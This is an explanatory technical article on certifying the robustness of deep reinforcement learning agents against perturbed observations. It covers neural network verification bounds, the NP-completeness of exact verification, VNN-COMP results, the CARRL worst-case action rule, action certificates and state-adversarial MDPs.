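When the set is a circle or diamond, Everett and colleagues compute the hidden units' ranges from the surrounding box and use the actual shape only in the final formula. They acknowledge that this inexact step can label a unit undecided even though it is active or inactive throughout the actual set.

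### Tighter bounds at a higher price

CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin, handles other activation functions and doesn't require the two lines to be parallel. For an undecided ReLU, it usually gives the lower line a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lines. The slope is 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and 0 otherwise. In the example, both lower lines now have a slope of 1. The bound for waiting rises to the exact value of 0.6, but the bound for going falls to −1, so CROWN isn't always tighter than Fast-Lin either.

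Any lower slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a program can search for the best one. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, adjusting the slopes step by step to raise the bound. According to the developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it optimises the hidden ranges and the final bound together. In the example, a slope of 0 for h₁ gives −0.5 for going, and slopes of 1 for both units give 0.6 for waiting. Both bounds are exact, but they need different slopes, so each action needs its own search. The search can stop at any point because every intermediate bound is valid.

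The full linear program does not need to choose a slope, because it requires each undecided unit to satisfy h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line together. A general solver then minimises the Q-value under these conditions. Given the same hidden ranges, the resulting bound is never looser than those from interval propagation, Fast-Lin or CROWN. It equals the exact minimum for each action in the example, but can be lower on larger networks. The method also takes a lot of computation, since its tightest version solves two linear programs for every hidden unit in addition to one for each action.

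Branch and bound improves a weak bound by dividing the problem. Splitting on h₁ produces one case with x ≤ 0, where h₁ is inactive, and one with x ≥ 0, where it is active. When x ≤ 0, h₂ is active too, so Fast-Lin is exact and gives −0.5 for going and 0.6 for waiting. When x ≥ 0, h₂ remains undecided, and Fast-Lin gives 0 for going. The exact minimum for going is therefore −0.5, found with one split. Waiting needs a second split. When x ≥ 0, Fast-Lin gives 0.27 for waiting, which is lower than the 0.35 from before the split because the slope for h₂ drops from 0.75 to 0.67. The 0.35 bound is still valid, so a program can keep it and split this case again at x = 1. Each unit is then either active or inactive throughout each piece, and the bound reaches 0.6.

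Exact solvers also have to settle whether each undecided unit is on or off. A mixed-integer program gives each of these units an extra variable that must be either 0 or 1, and allowing values in between turns it back into the full linear program. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs directly. The solver assigns a trial value to every quantity in the network and first adjusts these values to satisfy the linear equations. It then corrects a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input, which may break an equation again. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the solver avoids endless repairs by splitting the problem into an undecided unit's on and off cases once it has corrected that unit more than a set number of times. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear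 Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses these splits to describe Reluplex as a form of branch and bound.

| Method | Bound for go | Bound for wait | Cost | Practical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.5 | −0.4 | About two network evaluations | Very large networks, often with loose bounds |
| Fast-Lin | −0.875 | 0.35 | One backward pass per layer | Small controllers in milliseconds, image classifiers in up to tens of seconds |
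| CROWN | −1 | 0.6 | Similar to Fast-Lin | Similar to Fast-Lin |
| α-CROWN | −0.5 | 0.6 | CROWN repeated at each search step | Large networks on a graphics processor |
| Full linear program | −0.5 | 0.6 | A linear program per action, and two per hidden unit for the tightest version | Small and medium networks, usually offline |
| Branch and bound | −0.5 | 0.6 | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n undecided units | Large networks if few splits are needed |
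| Early exact solvers | −0.5 | 0.6 | Seconds to days | A few hundred hidden units |

How loose Fast-Lin's bound is in practice depends strongly on the network. Lütjens and colleagues cite results in which it was within 10% of the true bound, at 33 to 14,000 times the speed of exact verification. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) found much larger gaps when it compared the radii that Fast-Lin and a slower method could certify for image classifiers. Fast-Lin took less than two seconds, while the slower method ran for 60 seconds. On a typical input, Fast-Lin's radius was between 4% and 69% of the slower method's, depending on the model. The slower method also gives only a lower bound on the true radius, so Fast-Lin's share of the true radius could be even smaller.

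Everett and colleagues expect that newer methods could easily replace Fast-Lin in their defence, which uses only the final lower bounds.

### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

Once every undecided unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and one linear program finds the minimum. But n undecided units have 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is more than a billion for 30 units. Many patterns are impossible, such as "both off" in the two-unit example, and a good solver rules out large groups of them at once. Still, no known exact method avoids exponential growth on every network.

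Deciding whether the set contains a state where Q(s, a) is at most a given threshold is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the evidence for a "yes" answer is an on-off pattern, which a computer can check quickly by solving one linear program. Every other problem in NP can be translated into this one, so an algorithm that solved it quickly for all networks would solve all those problems quickly too.

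The usual proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into finding the lowest Q-value. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable x, the term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it penalises values between 0 and 1. If Q is the sum of all these terms, it is never negative and reaches 0 exactly when the formula has a solution, so finding the lowest Q-value would show whether a solution exists.

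This construction turns a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with c + 2v hidden units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAT ReLU benchmark, which uses networks of the same size and a similar construction. The benchmark contains 100 formulas with up to 100 variables, and four competing programs solved all of them. NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows, so many individual networks can still be easy.

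A certificate must instead show that no state in the set lowers the action's value to the threshold. Deciding this is co-NP-complete, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves the same for several robustness properties of ReLU networks. The problem can remain hard even with few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification can be NP-complete for narrow networks by storing an entire assignment in the base-4 digits of one input. However, its construction allows only inputs whose digits are all 1 or 3, a more unusual set than a sensor's error interval.

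### Speed during operation

In 2020, Everett and colleagues measured how long their agent took to choose an action with and without the Fast-Lin bounds. With the bounds, it took about three times as long on cartpole (0.68 milliseconds, up from 0.24) and six times as long in collision avoidance, where the agent has 11 actions (1.85 milliseconds, up from 0.30). Both times would still fit easily into a control loop that runs 100 times a second.

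These networks were small. The same paper reports that Fast-Lin can check a handwritten-digit classifier in under 200 milliseconds per image, and Lütjens and colleagues report tens of seconds for networks that classify small colour photographs. Graphics processors have since made bound propagation much faster, so these timings are out of date.

### What current verifiers can handle

The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, has compared programs on shared problems every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A program must prove that the property holds for every allowed input or find an input that violates it.

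α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound, won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Its developers told Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique for discarding parts of the input set had cut the running time by more than half on a control problem, the verification of Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its target and must decrease as the controller acts, so proving the decrease shows that the system is stable.

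α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built over two months with an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It solved 46% of the problems. Comparing the properties that it and α,β-CROWN proved on control benchmarks gives some idea of how much branch and bound adds:

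| Control benchmark, 2026 | Inputs | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: collision advice for aircraft | 5 | 139 | 54 |
| LinearizeNN: steering a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 59 | 14 |
| cersyve: safety of controllers over a whole state space | 2 to 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU: stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 68 | No result listed |

On each of these benchmarks, α,β-CROWN also found a counterexample for every property it didn't prove, so it solved all the problems. It did the same on a new set of 50 adaptive cruise control problems. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the properties in the quadrotor benchmark.

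ACAS Xu is the benchmark closest to a Q-network. Its networks map the positions and motion of two aircraft to one score for each possible turn advisory, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on these networks in 2017, and Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN typically needed 1.5 to 2.5 seconds for a proof, not counting start-up time.

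Two seconds is fast for checking a controller before deployment but slow for choosing an action. The robot in the pedestrian simulation would travel two metres in that time, and it would need a bound for each of its 11 headings. A defence could run branch and bound for a few milliseconds and use the best bound found so far, which is sound even if the search hasn't finished.

The competition gives only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. None of the 2026 benchmark descriptions identifies its network as a reinforcement learning policy, and the control properties cover larger regions of the state space than a typical sensor error would. A small radius around one reading should leave fewer units undecided and make the problem easier. But the control networks have at most six inputs, while a policy that plays Atari games takes in thousands of pixels.

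A network's number of parameters poorly predicts how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed only a few pixels to change. It solved only 38 of 60 problems on much smaller image classifiers. The organisers had chosen these problems partly because earlier runs had timed out after 1,000 seconds. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing exactly the same function, and this alone makes the properties harder to prove.

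### When listing the states is better

If the set contains only a few states, an agent can evaluate the network at each one and take the lowest value for each action. This method is exact apart from rounding and works for any architecture. In the Pong experiment of Everett and colleagues, a graphics processor can evaluate all ε + 1 possible images together, whereas Fast-Lin would need to compute ranges for all the hidden units of an image network.

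The 2020 timings give a rough estimate, for small networks, of when computing bounds is faster than evaluating each possible state separately. A decision with bounds took 2.8 times as long as an ordinary decision on cartpole and 6.2 times as long in collision avoidance. Evaluating the states one at a time would therefore have been faster for up to two states on cartpole and six in collision avoidance, and it would have been exact for any number of states.

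A continuous set can sometimes be reduced to a short list of points too. In the two-unit example, checking the ends and bends of the lines was enough. With many inputs, there are usually too many such points to check. A grid is another option if there is a proven limit on how fast the network's output can change. In that example, Q(go) changes by at most 2 per unit of x, and with grid points 0.5 apart, every state is within 0.25 of one. The lowest value on the grid is −0.5, so the true minimum is at least −0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = −1. With five grid points per input, cartpole's four inputs would require 625 evaluations, and each further input multiplies that number by five.

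Some observations have both continuous and discrete parts. For example, a robot's sensors may locate a pedestrian to within half a metre but not determine whether a door is open or closed. The robot can compute a linear lower bound on each action's value over the possible positions, once with the door open and once with it closed, and keep the lower result for each action. This is sound, and it avoids treating the door as a continuous input that could be half open.

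## Choosing the action with the best worst case

Once an agent has a lower bound for every action, it can choose the action with the highest bound. Lütjens and colleagues proposed this rule in 2019 and named it CARRL, short for Certified Adversarially-Robust Reinforcement Learning. Everett and colleagues added proofs about it in the journal version, accepted in January 2021. CARRL needs no retraining. It uses a DQN already trained on accurate observations and changes only how the agent compares actions.

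In symbols, the agent receives an observation o, computes a lower bound Q_l(o, a) for each action over the perturbation set, and takes

a_CARRL = the action a with the highest Q_l(o, a)

An ideal version would use Q_min(o, a), the exact minimum of Q(s, a) over the set. Everett and colleagues call the action it would choose the robust-optimal action. When the radius is zero, both quantities equal Q(o, a), so the agent acts like an ordinary DQN.

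The two-action network from the previous section shows how the choice depends on the radius. The robot observes x = 0.5, where going has a Q-value of 1 and waiting has 0.6. At radius 1, the Fast-Lin lower bounds are −0.875 for going and 0.35 for waiting, so the robot waits. At any radius r up to 0.5, both hidden units are active and the bounds are exact. The lowest value of going is then 1 − 2r, while waiting is worth 0.6 at every state in the set. These values are equal at r = 0.2, so the robot goes at smaller radii and waits at larger ones.

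### Avoiding a bad action

Everett and colleagues make three claims about the rule. The first is that it won't choose an action worth at most q at some state in the set if another action is worth more than q at every state in the set. The first action's minimum value is then at most q and the second's is above q, so the first can't be the robust-optimal choice. At radius 0.4, for example, going is worth only 0.2 at x = 0.1, and waiting is worth 0.6 throughout the set. With q = 0.5, the claim rules out going, the action a greedy robot would choose.

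The guarantee does not protect the agent when every action is bad in at least one of the possible states. The agent then takes the least bad action, which may still end in a collision.

The claim also assumes exact minima and can fail when the bounds are loose. At radius 0.4, interval propagation gives lower bounds of 0.2 for going and −0.2 for waiting, so a robot that compared these bounds would go. The claim holds for computed bounds under a slightly stronger condition. If the second action's lower bound is above q, the agent will avoid the first action, because a sound lower bound for the first action cannot exceed its true minimum.

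### Matching the ideal choice

CARRL can choose the robust-optimal action without exact bounds, as long as the bounds rank the actions correctly. The second claim is that CARRL chooses this action if the same strictly monotonic function g maps the exact minimum to the computed bound for every action, so that Q_l = g(Q_min). The function has to be increasing, since a decreasing one would reverse the order. Exact bounds satisfy the condition, and so do bounds that are all 0.3 too low. The interval bounds at radius 0.4 don't, because they reverse the order by turning minima of 0.2 and 0.6 into bounds of 0.2 and −0.2.

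An agent usually can't check this condition, because that would require the exact minima. But it can confirm the choice with less computation. The network's output for an action at any state in the set is an upper bound on that action's minimum. If each rejected action has a value below the chosen action's lower bound at some state in the set, the chosen action must be robust-optimal. At radius 1, going has a value of −0.5 at x = −0.5, which is below waiting's lower bound of 0.35, so a single evaluation of the network is enough to prove that waiting is the right choice under the rule.

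### Bounding the loss

The action with the best worst case may not be the best one for the true state. If s₀ is the true state and a** is the action with the highest Q-value there, the loss from using CARRL is Q(s₀, a**) − Q(s₀, a_CARRL). The agent knows neither s₀ nor a**, but the third claim bounds the loss anyway:

0 ≤ Q(s₀, a**) − Q(s₀, a_CARRL) ≤ max over a of Q_u(o, a) − Q_l(o, a_CARRL)

Here Q_u(o, a) is an upper bound on the action's value over the set. The proof has four steps:

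1. No action has a higher value at s₀ than a**, so the loss is at least zero.
2. The true state is in the set, so Q(s₀, a) ≤ Q_u(o, a) for every action. The best value at s₀ is therefore at most the highest of the upper bounds.
3. For the same reason, Q_l(o, a_CARRL) ≤ Q(s₀, a_CARRL).
4. Subtracting the lower limit in step 3 from the upper limit in step 2 gives the bound.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chose its action, so the formula holds for any action. Only the last term differs between actions. CARRL chooses the action that makes this term largest, so its action has the smallest bound of this form.

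For the robot at radius 1, the highest upper bound is 2.875 (for going) and the chosen action's lower bound is 0.35, so the certified loss is 2.525. The table compares the certified loss with the largest loss at any state in the set, measured by the network's Q-values.

| Radius | Lower bound for go | Lower bound for wait | CARRL's choice | Certified loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
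| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Go | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie | 0.8 | 0 for go, 0.8 for wait |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Wait | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −0.875 | 0.35 | Wait | 2.525 | 1.4 |

At radius 1 the certificate is 1.125 too high. Loose bounds on the network account for 0.625 of this, since exact bounds would give 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9. The remaining 0.5 comes from the formula, which subtracts the lowest value of waiting from the highest value of going even though the two occur at different states. At radius 0.1 the bounds are exact, and the formula causes the whole error. Going is worth between 0.8 and 1.2, so the certified loss is 0.4. The true loss is zero because going is better than waiting at every state in the set.

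The table also shows that choosing the best worst case can sacrifice a lot of value. At radius 0.3, waiting raises the lowest possible value from 0.4 to 0.6 but gives up 1.0 if x is really 0.8. Going could lose at most 0.2 compared with waiting. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible loss relative to the other action, would therefore choose to go, and would keep doing so up to a radius of 0.9. Which rule is better depends on the task. If 0.5 is the line between a near miss and a collision, the guaranteed 0.6 is worth a large loss in other cases.

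### Proving that the action stays the same

Zhang and colleagues instead use convex relaxations to check whether a perturbation could change the policy's action, without altering how the policy chooses it. For each action a other than the greedy action a*, they compute an upper bound on Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) over all states s in the set. If none of these bounds is above zero, a* has the highest Q-value throughout the set, and the policy's action is certified.

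For the robot, Q(wait) − Q(go) = 2h₂ − 1.4. At radius 0.1, the hidden unit h₂ is at most 0.6, so the difference is at most −0.2. This proves that the robot would go at every state in the set, including the true one.

Bounding the difference between two Q-values is often better than bounding each separately, because anything they have in common cancels, as h₁ does here. Suppose a nearby pedestrian lowers the value of every heading, so that one heading's value ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's is always 0.1 lower. The first heading is always better, but separate bounds can't show this because the two ranges overlap, whereas a bound on the difference can.

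Bounding differences between Q-values can also tighten the loss certificate. After choosing an action, the agent can bound how much better each alternative could be at the same state, and take the largest of these bounds and zero. At radius 0.1, this gives the correct loss of zero. At radius 1, Q(go) − Q(wait) = 1.4 − 2h₂, and since h₂ can't be negative, the loss is at most 1.4. This is the exact answer, and it is far below 2.525. The method requires computing one more bound for each alternative action.

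The two approaches agree whenever an action certificate exists. An action that is at least as good as all others at every state in the set also has the highest minimum, so the robust-optimal rule selects it too (up to ties). But an action can have the best worst case and still be second best at some states. CARRL then takes that action without a guarantee that the agent would choose it if it knew the true state.

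How often action certificates succeed depends heavily on training. Zhang and colleagues ran DQNs on four Atari games and measured the share of actions over 50 episodes that were certified not to change under any attack shifting each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. The share was zero for an ordinary DQN on Pong, Freeway and BankHeist. For networks trained with convex relaxations to keep their actions stable, it was 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner.

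An action without a certificate may still be stable. The RoadRunner agent scored about 44,700 with or without an attack, even though more than half of its actions had no certificate. Another Pong agent, trained against attacks instead of bounds, also won 21–0 under attack, though none of its actions were certified. In such cases, either the relaxation is too loose to prove that the action is stable, or the attack missed a damaging change.

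Other methods, such as policy smoothing, can also provide action certificates. Policy smoothing averages the Q-values over random noise, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses the gap between the best smoothed value and the others to compute a radius within which the best action does not change.

Both CARRL and the action certificate need a finite list of actions to compare. Everett and colleagues leave continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues partly address it with an upper bound on how far a perturbation can move the action. Their training method made this bound a few times smaller in all five continuous control tasks where they computed it. But the bound does not show which action would be better, and turning it into a bound on reward requires knowing how the environment responds to small changes in the action.

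### Policies without Q-values

Many reinforcement learning methods train a policy network that outputs action probabilities directly. Its last layer gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Everett and colleagues propose using CARRL with these networks by taking the action with the highest lower bound on its logit. An agent that must act randomly can instead apply softmax to the lower bounds and sample an action from the resulting probabilities.

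The calculation is the same, but the result is harder to interpret. A logit isn't an estimate of reward, so a lower bound on it doesn't limit how badly the action could turn out. Comparing logits across states is also unreliable, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits at the same state. Suppose the logits for turning left and right are 3 and 1 at one possible state, and 0 and 2 at another. The minima are 0 for left and 1 for right, so the agent turns right. Adding 5 to both logits at the second state doesn't change the policy's probabilities, but the minima become 3 and 1, so the agent turns left. Zhang and colleagues' action certificate avoids this problem because it uses differences between logits at the same state.

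Everett and colleagues also describe a rule that penalises actions whose value depends strongly on the true state. It chooses the action with the highest

Q_min(o, a) − λ · (Q_max(o, a) − Q_min(o, a))

where Q_max is the action's highest value in the set and λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, the computed bounds replace the exact minimum and maximum. With λ = 0 this is the robust-optimal rule, and with a very large λ the agent takes the least sensitive action regardless of its value.

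The authors note that this rule may sacrifice performance, as it does in the robot example. At radius 0.1, going is worth between 0.8 and 1.2, and waiting is always worth 0.6. With λ = 1, going scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and waiting scores 0.6, so the robot waits even though going is better at every possible state. The penalty lowers an action's score even for the possibility that it turns out better than expected. It could still be useful where predictable outcomes matter in themselves, but the paper's experiments test only the plain rule, without the penalty, on DQNs.

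### The attack in the experiments

Finding the worst-case observation exactly takes too much computation, so Everett and colleagues approximated it with a single gradient step in collision avoidance and cartpole. The attack finds the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state, computes how each input should change to make the network rank that action higher, and moves each input by its full radius in that direction. Because the network isn't linear, this step can miss more damaging observations inside the set. Everett and colleagues mention a multi-step gradient attack as an alternative but don't report results for it.

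How far a policy's return falls can depend heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked an unprotected policy for the one-legged Hopper robot, using the same radius for each attack. The average return fell from 3,168 to 1,799 under an existing attack that uses the value network, and to 734 under a combination of two attacks of their own.

The one-step attack also targets the unprotected policy. It searches for an observation that would mislead a greedy agent, which may not be the observation that harms CARRL most. In the two-action example with radius 1, suppose the true state is x = 1.4. The attacker can show any reading from 0.4 to 2.4, and a greedy robot would correctly choose to go whichever reading it received. A robot using CARRL, however, waits if the attacker shows 0.5, and loses 1.4. This caution is reasonable given the information available to the robot, but an attacker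 who understands the defence can exploit it.

The loss certificate also covers this attacker, because its proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the reading. The measured rewards, however, show only how CARRL performed against the attacks in the experiments.

### Collision avoidance

The collision-avoidance DQN had two hidden layers of 64 units and chose among 11 headings for the robot. In the main tests, the pedestrian walked straight to its goal at constant speed without trying to avoid the robot. The researchers ran 100 trials for each of five random seeds at every setting, with starting positions, goals and sizes that varied between seeds. They either adversarially shifted the pedestrian's observed position by up to 0.23 metres or added uniform noise of up to 0.5 metres along each axis.

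Both kinds of error made the ordinary DQN collide more often and earn less reward. Increasing CARRL's radius reduced collisions, especially when the errors were largest. The average reward rose until the radius reached about 0.1 metres and fell sharply beyond about 0.2 metres. A robot that avoids the pedestrian but never reaches its goal receives zero reward, which is better than a collision but far below the reward of 1 for arriving.

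Li and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they made policies more risk-averse in training. Some risk aversion raised the certified lower bound, but too much lowered it because the policies became overly cautious.

A simpler way to protect the robot is to treat the pedestrian as larger than he is. Everett and colleagues tried this with the pedestrian nearby and with him farther away. In both cases, every action's Q-value fell below CARRL's certified lower bound, so the simpler method was even more pessimistic than that loose bound. They explain that Q-values also reflect how the environment behaves, including how much the other agent cooperates. A larger pedestrian is a different situation from an ordinary pedestrian whose position is uncertain.

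### Cartpole

The cartpole network had two layers of four units each. The reward was the number of steps the pole stayed up, with a maximum of 200. The researchers averaged it over 200 random starts.

| Error | Ordinary DQN | With CARRL | CARRL's radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | – |
| Attack of 0.075 | 105 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Uniform noise up to 0.25 (2019 version) | 141 | 180 | 0.05 |

The attack result is the stronger evidence for the worst-case approach. The assumed radius was larger than the attacker's, so the set contained the true state at every step, as the certificate requires. In the noise experiment by Lütjens and colleagues, the radius was only a fifth of the noise limit. If the errors in the four inputs are independent, the set contained the true state in about one in 625 readings. CARRL still recovered much of the lost reward (the ordinary DQN reached 199 without noise),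 but almost none of that improvement came from its certificate.

For every size of attack and noise, a large enough radius made the average reward fall steeply. The agent then had to consider the whole range of possible positions, speeds and angles, so the lower bounds no longer helped it choose which way to push.

### Pong

The Pong agent used a much larger network with three convolutional layers and took the last four frames of the game as input. The attacker moved the ball down by a fixed number of pixels, up to seven. An ordinary DQN then placed its paddle too low and missed. The researchers played 50 games for each combination of the attacker's shift and CARRL's radius. The reward was the difference in points, from −21 to 21.

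The reward fell as the attacker's shift increased and recovered as CARRL's radius grew, usually peaking when the radius was about equal to the shift and declining beyond that. Everett and colleagues say the sensible response is to place the paddle in the middle of the possible ball positions, so that it at least touches the ball.

Because the agent evaluated the network at every ball position within its radius, it knew each action's exact minimum Q-value and always took the robust-optimal action. Loose bounds therefore can't explain why the reward fell at larger radii. The agent was guarding against ball positions that the attacker never used, and some of the network's Q-values at those positions may have been wrong.

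This attack is also quite predictable, because it always shifts the ball down, by the full allowance except near the edge of the playing area. An agent given this information could undo the shift, but CARRL is given only the direction and the maximum. The experiment shows that the rule works with a large image network, but not that it protects a Pong agent against arbitrary changes to the pixels.

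### Hostile pedestrians

In the test with hostile pedestrians, the robot's observations were accurate, and the researchers controlled the pedestrian's behaviour with a coefficient. At 0.5 he did half the work of avoiding a collision, and at 0 he walked straight to his goal. At negative values he decided once per second whether to aim at the robot's predicted position. The probability that he did was the coefficient's absolute value, so at −1 he was always trying to collide.

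Collisions increased as pedestrians became more hostile and decreased as the radius grew. The reward improved less than it had under false observations, but the best radius was above zero against every hostile pedestrian and tended to be larger against the more aggressive ones. CARRL made little difference when the pedestrian cooperated.

### The network's estimate and the true value

All the proofs above are about the network's output, and they apply to reward only if that output equals the true Q-values, written Q*. Everett and colleagues assume this, but also suggest a simple way to account for a difference between the output and Q*.

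If the network's output is within α of Q* for every state and action, subtracting α from each lower bound and adding it to each upper bound gives sound bounds on Q*. All the lower bounds fall by the same amount, so the agent takes the same action. The certified loss increases by 2α, since the upper term rises by α and the lower term falls by α. With α = 0.3, the robot's certified loss would rise from 2.525 to 3.125 at radius 1 and from 0.4 to 1.0 at radius 0.1.

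The action stays the same because the error is assumed to be the same everywhere. If the network were within 0.05 of the truth for going but only within 0.3 for waiting, the lower bounds at radius 0.3 would become 0.35 for going and 0.3 for waiting, so the robot should go. Errors are likely to be uneven in this way because an agent tries some actions more often than others in training.

Nobody can determine α by inspecting a trained network. Estimating it from test runs would give evidence only about the states visited, but the proof needs a bound that holds throughout the perturbation set. Everett and colleagues call guaranteeing that training converges a major open problem in deep learning, and they also leave open how to include uncertainty about unexplored states.

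Taking a minimum makes these errors matter more. CARRL may reject a safe action if the network greatly underestimates its value at just one state in the set. If the network overestimates a dangerous action's value at the state where the danger lies, the certified minimum will also be too high, and a better bounding method will not correct it. A larger radius adds states and so creates more chances for both errors. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that this was happening in collision avoidance at radii above 0.1, where the set began to include states far from the training data.

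Even if the network matched Q* perfectly, the certificate would not account for wrong readings at later steps.

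## Following the worst case through a whole episode

A Q-value assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step on. But a faulty sensor will probably still be faulty at that step, and an attacker has no reason to stop after corrupting one reading.

Suppose the robot can reach its goal by a detour or a shortcut. The detour is safe and worth 0.8 after discounting. The shortcut leads to a narrow passage where a pedestrian will step out on the left or the right, and the robot must pass on the other side. With accurate readings it always does, so the shortcut's Q-value is close to 1. If the robot's reading at the fork is exact, the perturbation set contains a single state, and the rule of Everett and colleagues chooses the shortcut with a certified loss of zero. In the passage, however, an attacker can make the pedestrian appear on the wrong side, so the robot can't tell which side is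 free. Its worst case is then a collision, worth about −0.25. The detour would have guaranteed about 1.05 more, even though the certificate at the fork was correct about the Q-values.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards R(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) by adding a perturbation set B(s) for every state. In true state s, an adversary ν picks a reading ν(s) from B(s). The policy π draws an action a from π(a | ν(s)), and the environment then moves from the true state s according to p(s′ | s, a). Their adversary is a fixed function of the current state, so it has no memory and doesn't change over time.

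The robust MDP is an older model in which the adversary changes the transition probabilities and the agent sees the true state. It suits a robot whose mass or friction is uncertain, while an SA-MDP suits a robot whose sensor readings are uncertain.

For a fixed policy, the worst-case value V(s) satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

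V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The adversary picks the reading o that gives the lowest result. V(s′) on the right is also a worst-case value, so the equation accounts for attacks at every later step. A program solves it by starting with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly replacing each value with the right-hand side. Zhang and colleagues prove that each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99 and values of up to 100, about 920 sweeps bring the error below 0.01.

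The proof treats the adversary's task as an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the readings and its rewards are the agent's losses. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that needs no memory or randomness, so if the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless, the adversary gains nothing from using either. The method requires known transition probabilities and a finite list of states, which a robot in continuous space doesn't have.

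### When no policy is best everywhere

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. Zhang and colleagues show why with an example that has three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, arranged in a circle. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next one. It earns 1 for moving out of S₁ and for staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one. The table gives the worst-case values for γ = 0.99.

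| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, half and half | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the first policy is optimal and earns 100 from every state. The adversary reduces this to zero by showing S₁ as S₂ and the other two states as S₁, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The other three policies don't depend on the reading, so the attack can't affect them.

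Ordinary MDPs always have a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one in every state. Here the random policy earns 50 everywhere, and each of the eight deterministic policies earns less than that in at least one state.

There is also no optimal stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current reading and is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, as "always stay" does, which requires staying after every reading the adversary could show there. One of those readings is S₁, so the policy would also stay in S₁ and earn nothing from there, while the random policy earns 50.

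This result depends on requiring one policy to be best from every starting state. If the designer fixes the probabilities of the starting states, a finite problem has a best stationary policy, because the expected worst-case value is a continuous function of the policy's action probabilities and must have a maximum. Memory can also help, since an agent that knows it starts in S₁ can ignore its readings, move once and then stay forever, which earns the full 100 under any attack. Zhang and colleagues leave history-dependent policies and other definitions of optimality to later work.

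### How much value a changed policy can lose

Zhang and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require solving the Bellman equation. It uses the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a false reading changes the probability of turning left from 0.7 to 0.6 and that of turning right from 0.3 to 0.4, the distance is 0.1. Let d be the largest distance that any allowed reading can cause in any state. The value lost to the attack is then at most αd, where

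α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest absolute reward

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. No return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is informative only if d is below about 0.005, meaning the attacker can shift less than half a percentage point of probability. For a greedy DQN, d is either 0 or 1, so the bound either repeats what action certificates already prove or allows a loss of 19,802, when the largest possible loss is 100. The proof also appears to omit a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. Restoring it gives α = 2/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 here.

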